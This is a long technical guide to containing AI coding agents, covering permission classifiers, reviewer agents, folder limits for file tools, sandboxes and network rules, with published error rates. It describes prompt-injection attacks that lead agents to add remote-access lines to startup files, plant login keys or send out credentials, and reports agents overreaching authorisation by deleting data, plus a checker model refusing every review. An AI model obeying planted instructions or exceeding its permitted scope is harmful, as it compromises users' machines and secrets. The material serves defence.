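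A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that seem to contain planted instructions. To succeed, an attack has to influence the agent despite any warning and then get it to propose an action that the classifier accepts.

### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages to save time. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

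| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear actions that the first has flagged, but it cannot flag new ones. It therefore prevents many false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, the classifier would block about one in twelve harmless actions, and a developer might well turn it off.

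The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In these cases, an agent overreached while trying to help, with no attacker involved. Neither this set nor the data thefts measure how often auto mode would let an attacker open a shell or add a login key.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

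### What auto mode blocks and what happens next

In March the default settings had more than twenty block rules. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review on shared systems. The security rules cover persistence, such as installing login keys or scheduled jobs, and changes to the agent's own permissions. Anthropic's current list adds connections that would expose a service on the user's computer to the public internet.

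The user can override some of these rules but not others. According to Anthropic, the built-in rule against data exfiltration applies even when the user asks for the action. The persistence rule seems to belong to a weaker category, which the user can override by describing the exact action. A general request, such as one to clean up a project, isn't enough.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to publish anything yet. The classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. Claude Code may drop the message that set the limit when it shortens a long conversation, so a deny rule is safer for anything important.

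When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a notice that usually includes the rule that applied, and it can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the classifier returns no usable result, the action doesn't run.

During an unattended run, there is often nobody available to approve an action. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either threshold, but the current version blocks the action and lets the agent keep working. An agent following planted instructions could keep trying, so unattended runs need other limits.

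### Attack tests and real sessions

By August, Anthropic had tested auto mode against synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Apollo had kept some attacks back for the second test. Of these, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had already studied. The attacks covered data theft and other failures, so the 7% figure isn't specific to changes to startup files.

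Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to rate how serious each harmful action was and to check whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting data from a live system, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

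These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates for all sessions are presumably much lower. The comparison also doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may have been more likely to choose manual approval. Still, the results are consistent with the tester study's finding that most people don't catch much by approving each action.

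### When the request leaves too much unsaid

An independent test produced much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to change or delete. One request was to delete old experiment files, but it didn't specify that only the user's own files should be deleted.

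They then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The rates in the original column come from a repeat test. During the actual tasks, they were 54%, 93% and 80%. The Claude Code rate changed from 54% to 67% partly because it is based on only 24 actions.

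For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the action broke appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result, so most of these mistakes were not really failures to recognise danger. A person reviewing the same information might have approved many of them too.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The checkers also wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of permitted actions, down from between 10% and 42%. A user can get some of this benefit by saying whose files the agent may change and in which folder. However, the test involved no attackers, and it stated the limits completely, which a busy user may not do.

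A stronger checking model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, misses in Claude Code fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the model had refused every second-stage review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another test, the number of legitimate actions it blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. A low miss rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many legitimate actions the checker blocked.

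### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex runs in a sandbox where, by default, it has no network access and can usually change only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Actions within those limits run without review. If the agent needs to go beyond them, it asks for approval. In Auto-review mode, a second agent, rather than the user, decides whether to approve the request.

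OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action. It can also look up missing information without changing anything. Tool results can help the reviewer by showing who owns a file or where an instruction came from, but they can also expose it to planted text.

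The policy is meant to block actions that send secrets to untrusted places, search for credentials, weaken security broadly or lastingly, or cause damage that is hard to reverse. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. It stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

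*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's own use with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overreaching actions. It missed 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run code remotely, steal secrets or upload files. That rose to 9.8% when the set also included attacks that deleted or altered data, but the researchers thought many of those cases weren't serious enough to block.

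OpenAI wrote those tests and ran them on its own product. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, planted instructions got past Auto-review more than 0.7% of the time, so that figure is probably too low as a general rate. Yang and colleagues' rates for Codex are hard to compare with either result because they had the reviewer check commands inside the sandbox, which Auto-review normally skips.

Auto-review depends heavily on what the user lets the agent do without review. If she makes the whole home folder writable to avoid interruptions, many edits that the reviewer would have examined go through unchecked. OpenAI recommends giving write access only to the folders that the work needs.

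### Running the command in a copy first

All these checks can be wrong about what a command will do. The same standard command to clean and rebuild a project may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper to deal with this. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and Caper handles each shell command as follows:

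1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command with the network turned off, records what happens and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report listing changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of secrets.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task and the conversation.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

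Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request could lead to harm through planted instructions, the agent's mistakes or a dangerous request. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a program the user asks the agent to run secretly damages a file. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless program.

| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
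|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are safety models that judge text. YoloFS holds back file changes for the user to review, and here the agent had to notice and undo the damage itself.

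The auto mode row doesn't show the error rates of Anthropic's actual product, because Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier. A fairer comparison is between auto mode's classifier and Caper when both run inside Claude Code with the same models. On SABER, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with the classifier and in 10.0% with Caper. The gap was much wider on YoloFS-Ext, at 62.7% with the classifier and 6.9% with Caper.

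Caper's language model blocked 1.0% of the safe twins when it received a report of the observed effects. Without the report, it blocked 61.8%, because it couldn't tell a harmless program from a harmful one. When a model predicted the effects instead, harmful outcomes fell to 3.9%, but Caper's model still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

On SABER, Caper reduced the share of tasks the agent safely completed from 57.4% with no check to 48.6%. Each decision took about three seconds, plus half a second for the snapshot and recording.

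Caper is most useful when an agent has to run unfamiliar scripts or build programs inside a container. It is less suitable for work on remote services, because restoring a snapshot can't unsend a message or undo a change on another computer. It also reviews only shell commands and leaves file edits to the host. One run doesn't show everything a program might do later. Neither benchmark included an attacker trying to get past Caper.

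### One request through each check

Suppose an agent proposes to add a line to the user's startup file that would open remote access whenever she starts a terminal. In one case, she asked for it. In the other, she asked for a summary of a document that contained the instruction to add the line. The likely results below are based on how each system works, not on tests.

| Check | What it could know | She asked for it | The document asked for it |
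|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | The command and the file it would change | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
| Auto mode | The edit and her own messages | Uncertain | Should be blocked |
| Auto-review | The edit, her messages and the document's text | Uncertain | Should be blocked |
| Caper | The added line, her task and the conversation | Uncertain | Should be blocked |

CARE has to return the same result in both cases because it doesn't receive her request. If she has a good reason for the change, she will have to make it by hand. If the agent uses a file tool instead of a shell command, CARE has nothing to check. A location rule like the one in PegasusAI Studio would cover the file tool and prompt her in both cases.

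In auto mode, a specific request can probably override the persistence rule, but the rule against opening the computer to the internet may also apply. The planted version should fail because none of her messages mentions remote access. Failure is less certain if she told the agent to follow whatever the document said, as the user did in the 2025 demonstrations. Anthropic says such a general request doesn't count as consent, but misjudged consent was the main cause of the misses in its March test.

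Codex would review the edit only if the startup file was outside the folders Codex can write to. The reviewer could trace the instruction to the document and treat that as evidence against the edit, unless the document misled the reviewer too. If the user asks for the edit herself, two parts of the policy conflict, because it allows some risky actions that a user explicitly requests but is also meant to block lasting damage to security.

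Caper would show its model the new line, but running the command wouldn't open a terminal, so the line itself wouldn't run. The model has to work out what the line will do later, though its instructions tell it to look for changes that take effect at startup. In SABER's persistence tasks, harm occurred in 7.4% of cases with Caper, 9.3% with CARE, 16.7% with auto mode and 20.4% with no check. The difference between Caper and CARE is one task, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour running the command first for this type of attack.

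Neither these checks nor the agent's own model can determine whether the person typing owns the computer, so a check that follows the user's wishes may also allow an action that a visitor requested.

### Whether one model should guard another

A common objection to using one language model to guard another is that the same text may mislead both. When auto mode came out, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it doesn't behave the same way every time. He preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on file and network access. Johann Rehberger's later attack on auto mode supports the concern about AI-based protection.

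The developers reply that the two models have different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Developers can also test and improve the reviewer separately. Anthropic responds by withholding the tool results and the agent's arguments for its actions from the classifier.

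Anthropic's design deals more directly with the worry that an agent and its checker read the same text, because a planted document never reaches the classifier. OpenAI's reviewer may read the same document as the agent, so its protection depends more on judging the text correctly. Neither design makes the checker's decisions predictable, and both companies say their checks don't guarantee safety. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

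A second reviewer model can catch a mistake the first one misses, but it can also reject many legitimate requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 1,215 access requests, 767 of them legitimate. The best reviewer wrongly approved one request. Adding a second reviewer after it prevented that mistake but also rejected another 171 legitimate requests. Users who face that many false refusals may give the agent broader permissions or turn the checks off.

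Anthropic says that auto mode is meant mainly for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. A classifier is a reasonable choice for long tasks where the user would soon stop reading prompts. It can also be combined with the sandbox that Willison prefers. Codex uses both by default when Auto-review is on, and Claude Code users can turn on a sandbox alongside auto mode.

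## Limiting what a file tool can read and change

A folder limit blocks access to any file outside the allowed folder, whatever the reason for the request, while a permission classifier has to judge whether the user wanted the action. In the 2025 tests, a limit narrower than the whole home folder would have kept Claude away from the startup and login-key files even if nobody had recognised the attack.

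### Choose the narrowest folder

The tool should have access only to the smallest folder that contains the files for the task. For a developer, that is usually one project's folder. Someone who wants help with a report can copy the relevant documents into a new folder. If a developer instead grants access to a parent folder, such as the one that holds all her projects, she won't have to choose a folder again later, but the tool will also have access to everything she adds to it in future.

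Limiting the file tool to a narrow folder keeps an agent that follows planted instructions away from other projects, personal documents and the startup files in the home folder. When a task needs a file from elsewhere, the user has to copy the file in, or add another folder and restart the host. If this happens every day, adding the one folder she keeps needing is much safer than allowing the whole home folder, which she may be tempted to do.

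The allowed folder should be set in the tool server's own configuration. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also has a feature called roots, which lets a host tell a server which folders are relevant. The MCP specification describes roots as guidance rather than access control, and nothing in the protocol makes a server stay inside them. MCP's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* explains that the July 2026 version deprecated the feature, partly because few hosts supported it. If a host offers a project picker, the user should find out whether picking a project restricts the server or only tells it where to look.

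### Separate reading from writing

In many tasks, an agent reads far more files than it changes. An agent that summarises fifty reports has to open all fifty but create only one file. If the reports are read-only, a planted instruction in one of them can't make the file tool alter the others.

The MCP project's file server normally allows reading and writing in every folder on its list. Its setup instructions, which crypto-deploy reproduces, describe how to run the server in a container and mark folders there as read-only. Some other servers have a read-only mode, including GitHub's server and a rival file server listed on Glama, a directory of tool servers. About 17% of users of GitHub's server turn this mode on, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

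A container takes more work to set up than a list of folders. The agent also can't edit a read-only original, so the user has to copy the finished version across herself. She should keep backups or use version control for the writable folders, because the official server overwrites existing files without asking, according to a rival's comparison on Glama.

Read-only access still carries risks. The agent can read a secret and send it out through another tool, or read a document that contains planted instructions.

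### Block writes to files that other programs run or trust

Some files need protection even when the agent has a good reason to work nearby:

- Startup files, scheduled jobs and login-key files.
- Version-control hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a developer records or fetches changes.
- Editor settings, some of which can start a program when the developer opens the project.
- The agent's configuration and allow rules, and lists of tool servers.

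Blocking these writes stops the delayed attacks that a user is least likely to notice. Restricting the tool to a narrow folder usually already blocks writes to startup files, scheduled jobs and login keys. The other targets are often inside the project, many in hidden folders, so they need a separate rule.

Claude Code's list of protected locations also covers the folders for version control, hooks and two common editors, according to Anthropic. In most modes, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve writes to these folders, but the mode that bypasses permissions removes this protection. Anthropic says deny rules apply in every mode, so they are the better choice for a file that the agent should never change. Asking the agent in CLAUDE.md to leave hooks alone is much weaker, because Claude Code enforces the permission rules itself, whereas instructions only "shape what Claude tries to do".

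The host can reject a forbidden write before the tool server receives it, and the server can refuse any that get through. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing each defence in the earliest component with enough information and authority to enforce it, with a second component as a fallback. A user should check the limits in both the host and the server, because a host's rule for its own editing tool may not cover a separate file server.

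Ordinary file permissions don't solve the problem, because a local tool server normally runs under the file owner's account. The scanner that Radosevich and Halloran built recommended strict permissions on the login-key file. The usual strict setting lets only the owner change the file, which blocks other accounts but not a server running under the owner's account.

Blocking these writes means the user has to make the changes by hand, and an installer that adds a line to a startup file may fail when the agent runs it through a restricted tool. Most people rarely change these files, so the inconvenience is small. A list of forbidden files will always have gaps, since each new development tool may bring its own configuration file. It is safer to list the places where the agent can write and block everything else.

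### Why a project folder is not safe in itself

Restricting the file tool to one project prevents it from directly editing files elsewhere on the developer's computer, but code that the agent leaves in the project can still change those files. When the developer builds the program or runs its tests, that code runs with her account's full rights unless she confines it. A malicious line in a build script could then edit a startup file that the file tool couldn't reach.

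Build scripts and lists of required packages change less often than other code, so a file tool can ask the user to approve each edit to them without interrupting often. The same rule would be impractical for source code and tests, which a coding agent edits constantly. Protecting only the tests would achieve little, because running a test also runs the source code it checks. A rule based on a file's location can't distinguish a harmful line of source code from a useful one.

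The developer has to review changes to those files before she runs the code, or run it in a sandbox. Review takes time, and she may miss something in a large change. She should still review the changes before publishing them, because colleagues and automated build services may run the code even if she never does.

### Keep secrets outside the readable area

Projects often contain passwords or keys for online services, commonly in a settings file that the program reads when it starts. According to the Glama comparison, the official file server doesn't block such files, while the rival blocks common types by default. Blocking by file name helps, but it misses keys pasted into notes or source code.

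Moving the secrets out of the allowed folder is more dependable. A developer can keep them in the operating system's password store and put dummy values in the project for tests. The file tool then has nothing valuable to reveal, even if planted instructions lead the agent to look. However, she and everyone else who works on the program have to change how it finds its keys. If an old key remains in the project's version history, she should also replace that key, because deleting it from the current files leaves the old copy readable.

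A folder limit doesn't cover environment variables, the source of the keys in the 2025 credential theft. Each tool server should receive only the keys it needs.

### How a server enforces an allowed folder

All of these limits depend on the server correctly identifying which file a request would open. The request gives the file's location as a text path, and a path that seems to stay inside the allowed folder can lead out of it. It may include steps up to a parent folder or pass through a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location on the computer, much like a shortcut. Both have everyday uses, so their presence alone doesn't indicate an attack.

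The server therefore has to find the real location before deciding. The official Python toolkit for building tool servers has a function for this, and Model Context Protocol's *path_security* describes how it works:

1. It finds the real location of the allowed folder.
2. It rejects any requested path that starts from the top of the disk instead of from that folder.
3. It joins the request to the folder and follows every upward step and link to the final destination.
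4. It checks that the destination is inside the allowed folder, and returns an error if it isn't.

The toolkit also has a quicker check that examines only the text of the path. It detects upward steps that would leave the folder, but not links that lead outside it, because the text doesn't show where a link leads.

Even the full check is correct only at the moment it runs, because another program could replace a folder with a link just before the server opens the file. For folders that other programs may be changing, the documentation recommends opening files in a way that refuses links, or having the operating system enforce the limit.

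The MCP project's own file server, the one in the 2025 tests, had two flaws in its folder check. Beber writes in *EscapeRoute* that he reported them on 30 March 2025. CVE-2025-53110 gave access to some folders next to the allowed one. CVE-2025-53109 was worse, because it could expose any file on the disk that the server's account could open. Beber used it to write a file that made macOS open the calculator at the user's next login, and an attacker could have made it start something else.

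During his tests, the server let Claude open a folder that was not on its list of allowed folders. Claude pointed this out only afterward, commenting that it might be a security vulnerability.

Version 2025.7.1, released on 1 July 2025, fixed both flaws, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025). For the three months before that, users who had listed only one folder had less protection than they would expect from their configuration. Servers installed before July 2025 and never updated still have the flaws.

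### Tool servers that reach beyond their purpose

Servers built for other purposes may also open files. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for tools that could reach files their stated purpose didn't justify. They point out that approving a tool call doesn't restrict which files the server's process can open.

Huang and colleagues began with public registries and narrowed the collection in stages:

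| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers they tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers they sorted by purpose and file access | 4,806 |
| Sorted servers with some kind of file access | 2,131 |
| Sorted servers with file access but not classed as file servers | 787 |
| Confirmed cases of a tool revealing or reaching files it shouldn't | 150 |

The 787 servers are 16.4% of those sorted, but they aren't all necessarily unsafe. A server that gives an agent long-term memory would be counted, even though it may have to save notes to disk. A language model assigned the categories, and the researchers had no independent labels to check them against. They treat the figure as a reason to look more closely.

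The 150 cases are much stronger evidence. The researchers put a fake credential outside the area that each tool seemed to need, then ran three tests:

1. Without a sandbox, a harmful request had to succeed, normally by returning the fake credential.
2. With a sandbox, an ordinary request had to work.
3. With the same sandbox, the harmful request had to fail.

The study counted a case only if it met all three conditions, so it shows that a sandbox can stop these problems without breaking the tool, but "150 out of 150" isn't a success rate for sandboxes. The 150 cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate for tool servers, because the researchers tested candidates they already considered likely to fail.

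Huang and colleagues didn't measure how accurately their system identified the files a tool needed, so some of the access may have been legitimate. They also concentrated on reading. In one separate test, they made a server write a file outside its storage folder, but didn't look for unauthorised writes systematically.

In 38 of the 150 cases, the server had a check that failed to contain the request. This may be partly because developers write these checks themselves. According to the study, the official TypeScript toolkit has no built-in function to keep a path inside a folder, and most of the flawed checks in the study's code scan were in servers from that ecosystem.

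The best-known server in the study was Anthropic's Git server, which lets an agent work with version control. Two flaws could expose files outside the project, including private login keys. Version 2025.9.25 removed one of the affected tools. Version 2026.1.14 fixed the other by using the standard Git program, which rejects files from outside the project.

Someone who has carefully restricted her file server may still have another local server with access to the same files. She should check which files every local server can open, whatever its name or description suggests.

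### What tool annotations can and can't tell a host

Huang and colleagues propose that each tool should declare which files it needs, so that the host can show this to the user and enforce it. MCP already has tool annotations, which are labels a server attaches to its tools, but they contain much less information. The Model Context Protocol blog describes four that concern a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | What it states | Assumed if missing | What a host might do with it |
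|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the approval prompt |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes | Check the result for planted instructions |

The defaults are cautious, so hosts should treat a tool with no annotations most strictly. Many servers supply no annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

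Annotations are hints because their accuracy depends on whoever wrote the server. A malicious publisher can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, and a host that skips the approval prompt for read-only tools would then run it. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, according to the blog, most hosts trust any server the user has installed.

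A "read-only" label can also mislead when it is accurate. It means that a tool makes no changes, but it doesn't indicate which files the tool reads. A tool that returned the user's private login key could still be read-only, and most of the confirmed cases in Huang and colleagues' study involved revealing file contents.

A company that runs its own tool servers can reasonably use annotations to reduce prompts, but annotations from a stranger's server are useful as little more than descriptions. The blog advises developers to rely on fixed controls, such as a sandbox or network limits, for safety guarantees.

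### A policy for one project

Consider again the developer who maintains a small open-source project. Her file tool could open the folder that holds all her projects, and she now restricts it to this one:

| Permission | Paths | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reference documents, sample data, the licence | The agent may need them but has no reason to change them |
| Read and write | Source code, tests, documentation | This is the agent's normal work, and she reviews it before running or publishing it |
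| Read, and write after approval | Build scripts, the package list, settings for automated builds, the agent's instruction file | Other programs or later sessions act on them, and they seldom change |
| Never read or write | The version-control folder and its hooks, editor and agent configuration, tool-server lists, secrets, and everything outside the project, including startup files, login keys and scheduled jobs | A change could run code or open access later, or the contents are sensitive |

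Any path she has forgotten belongs in the last row. If the agent needs it, she will see an error and can decide then whether to allow access.

She can enforce most of this by running the file server in a container, with the first group read-only and the last group left out. The host has to handle the approvals. If it can't require approval for particular files, she can make the third group read-only too and edit those files herself.

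The plain-text startup-file request that succeeded in the 2025 tests would fail under this policy. Claude's first call would list only the project's folders, and its second would search them and find no startup file. If Claude guessed the file's location and tried to read or edit it anyway, the server would return an error, regardless of Claude's willingness to help, how the request was worded, or whether it came from the user or a planted document. The attempts to add a login key would fail the same way.

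An attacker who knew about the policy could target a different file. If the attacker told the agent to put the same command in a build script, the developer would get an approval prompt, which she might accept without understanding it. The agent could hide the command in a test without prompting her, and it would run the next time the tests ran unless she noticed it in review.

The policy also covers only the file tool. Her agent's unconfined shell tool could still change the startup file with a single command.

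## Confining the shell tool and local servers

A folder limit works for a file tool because each request includes the path of the file to open. A shell tool receives only a command, and the program it starts can open files and run other programs that are not listed in that command. To protect the developer's startup file from her agent, the operating system can block the program when it tries to change the file.

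### Why the operating system has to set the limits

The command to run a project's tests looks the same whether the tests check arithmetic or copy the user's login keys. A list of permitted programs doesn't help much either, because many package installers and build tools normally start other programs.

Flowise, a product for building AI agents, let users launch only certain programs and removed special characters from what they typed. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported in April 2026 that researchers got past both checks in one step because one of the permitted programs could start any other.

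A program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and a sandbox adds rules about which requests the kernel will grant. The rules depend on the file or connection involved, so the wording of the command makes no difference. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and its limits also cover any script or program that a command starts. If a test tries to edit the startup file, the edit fails, however many programs lie between the test and the agent's original command.

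### Sandbox, container, virtual machine or separate account

| | Files | Processes | Credentials | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on the user's machine | Can write only to chosen folders, but can often read more | Run on the user's system, and pass the limits on to programs they start | Keys in readable files stay readable unless the user blocks them | The sandbox can block it or send it through a filter |
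| Container | Has its own files, plus any folders the user shares | Normally see only each other, but use the computer's kernel | Only those the user passes in or shares | Usually open for outgoing connections unless the user restricts it |
| Virtual machine | Has its own disk, plus any folders the user shares | Run on a separate kernel | Only those the user passes in or shares | Depends on the settings, and often open for outgoing connections |
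| Separate account | Has its own files, plus whatever other accounts let it read | Run on the user's system, but can't control her programs | Its own saved logins | The same as the user's, unless a firewall rule singles it out |

A sandbox on the user's own machine has the least overhead. It starts almost instantly, and the agent can use the tools the user has already installed, although some programs fail when they can't write where they expect to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that Claude Code's sandbox allows reading, limits writing to the workspace and denies network access by default. A command could therefore read a key stored outside the workspace, and only the network rule would stop it from sending the key out. The user can also block access to specific locations, which is worth doing for login keys and cloud passwords.

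Commands can bypass this kind of sandbox because a part of Claude Code that runs outside it decides for each command whether to apply the limits. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can get a command run without those limits. The instruction file found in the Downloads folder was an attempt at something similar with Codex.

In a container, the agent can open only the container's own files and the folders the user has shared. The developer would share her project folder but not her home folder. She has to install the project's tools inside the container, which can take an afternoon for a complicated project. She should also not let the agent control the container software, since a program with that access can usually start another container that has the whole disk. Because containers use the computer's own kernel, a flaw in the kernel could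 let a program escape. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat service in containers with an extra layer, called gVisor, between the program and the kernel. It also offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can work unattended.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the simulation. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because people who don't write software can't be expected to judge shell commands. The machine receives the folder the user picked and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stay outside it in the operating system's password store.

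Virtual machines need more memory and take longer to start. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and kept only the execution of its code inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this is no substitute for live monitoring.

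Running the agent under a separate user account needs no extra software. If that account has no administrator rights, the agent normally can't change the developer's startup files or add a login key to her account. But some systems let accounts read parts of each other's home folders, the network stays open, and sharing project files between two accounts is awkward. An attacker could also leave a scheduled job in the agent's account that keeps running after the session ends. A separate account is better than running the agent under the developer's own account, but weaker than the other options unless she adds network rules.

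For the developer's project, a container is probably the best choice, as long as she also runs the tests and builds inside it rather than in her own terminal.

### Incoming connections

The listening shell in the 2025 tests waited on the victim's computer for an attacker to connect. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would leave the shell running but make it unreachable from other machines.

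This rule has to apply to the whole computer, because when a terminal starts a shell from a line in the startup file, that shell runs outside the agent's sandbox and isn't subject to its network rules. A home router usually blocks connections from the internet, but it doesn't protect a laptop from other devices on the same network, or when the laptop is connected to a different network, such as a café's.

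Blocking incoming connections also stops an attacker from logging in with a key they added, unless the firewall allows remote logins. If the developer needs remote login, the firewall has to allow it, and the attacker's key would work as hers does. She can limit the rule to addresses she uses, or allow remote login only over a private network. If she never uses remote login, she should turn it off.

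Firewalls generally ignore connections that start and end on the same computer, so a malicious web page open in the user's browser may be able to reach a local tool server that listens for connections. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends that local servers communicate over standard input and output, which only the host can use. A server that has to listen should require an authorisation token or restrict access in some other way.

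### Outgoing connections

In 0DIN's demonstration with Claude Code, the victim's computer opened the connection to the attacker. A firewall rule against incoming connections does not stop this, because firewalls normally allow replies on a connection the computer opened. The user also needs a rule that limits where the agent's commands can connect.

The safest starting point is to block everything and then permit the few services the work requires. Claude Code's sandbox does this with a proxy, a program that passes network traffic on:

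1. A command inside the sandbox has no direct route to the internet and can only reach the proxy, which runs outside.
2. The proxy checks the requested domain against the permitted ones.
3. If the domain is new, the proxy asks the user.
4. If she agrees, the proxy makes the connection.

The rule also has to cover DNS, the internet's address directory, because 0DIN stored the code its attack fetched there. A filter that checks only web traffic and lets programs look up any address directly could miss that fetch.

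Strict rules on outgoing traffic take some upkeep, because installing packages, downloading documentation and publishing code each need a permitted domain. If one is missing, a build may fail with an unhelpful error. The developer could allow the package registry while she installs what the project needs, then turn off network access for the rest of the work.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any key it can read. Without file limits, it could change a file that another program runs outside the sandbox, and that program would have full network access.

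An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why these limits matter even when the model is good at spotting planted instructions. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup work. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so nothing about their source was suspicious.

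Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would work in such a case, though it doesn't report repeating the exercise with those limits in place. The limits would have to be firm, because an employee who already believed the email might well have said yes if the proxy had asked about the new domain.

### Fewer prompts, and what the defaults cover

In internal use, Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

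The post doesn't give the number of people or sessions behind the figure, and the drop would probably be smaller for a project that constantly needs new network services. The figure also counts interruptions rather than attacks. Fewer prompts may still improve security, since the testers in Anthropic's August 2026 study caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Nobody seems to have tested whether people with a sandbox judge the remaining prompts better.

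The protection a user gets without changing anything depends on the product:

| Product | Sandbox by default | What the limits are |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Writes only in the workspace, and no network access without permission |
| Codex | On | Usually writes only in the workspace, and no network access |
| Claude Cowork | On, as a virtual machine | Code the agent runs can reach only the shared folders, and a filter restricts its network access |

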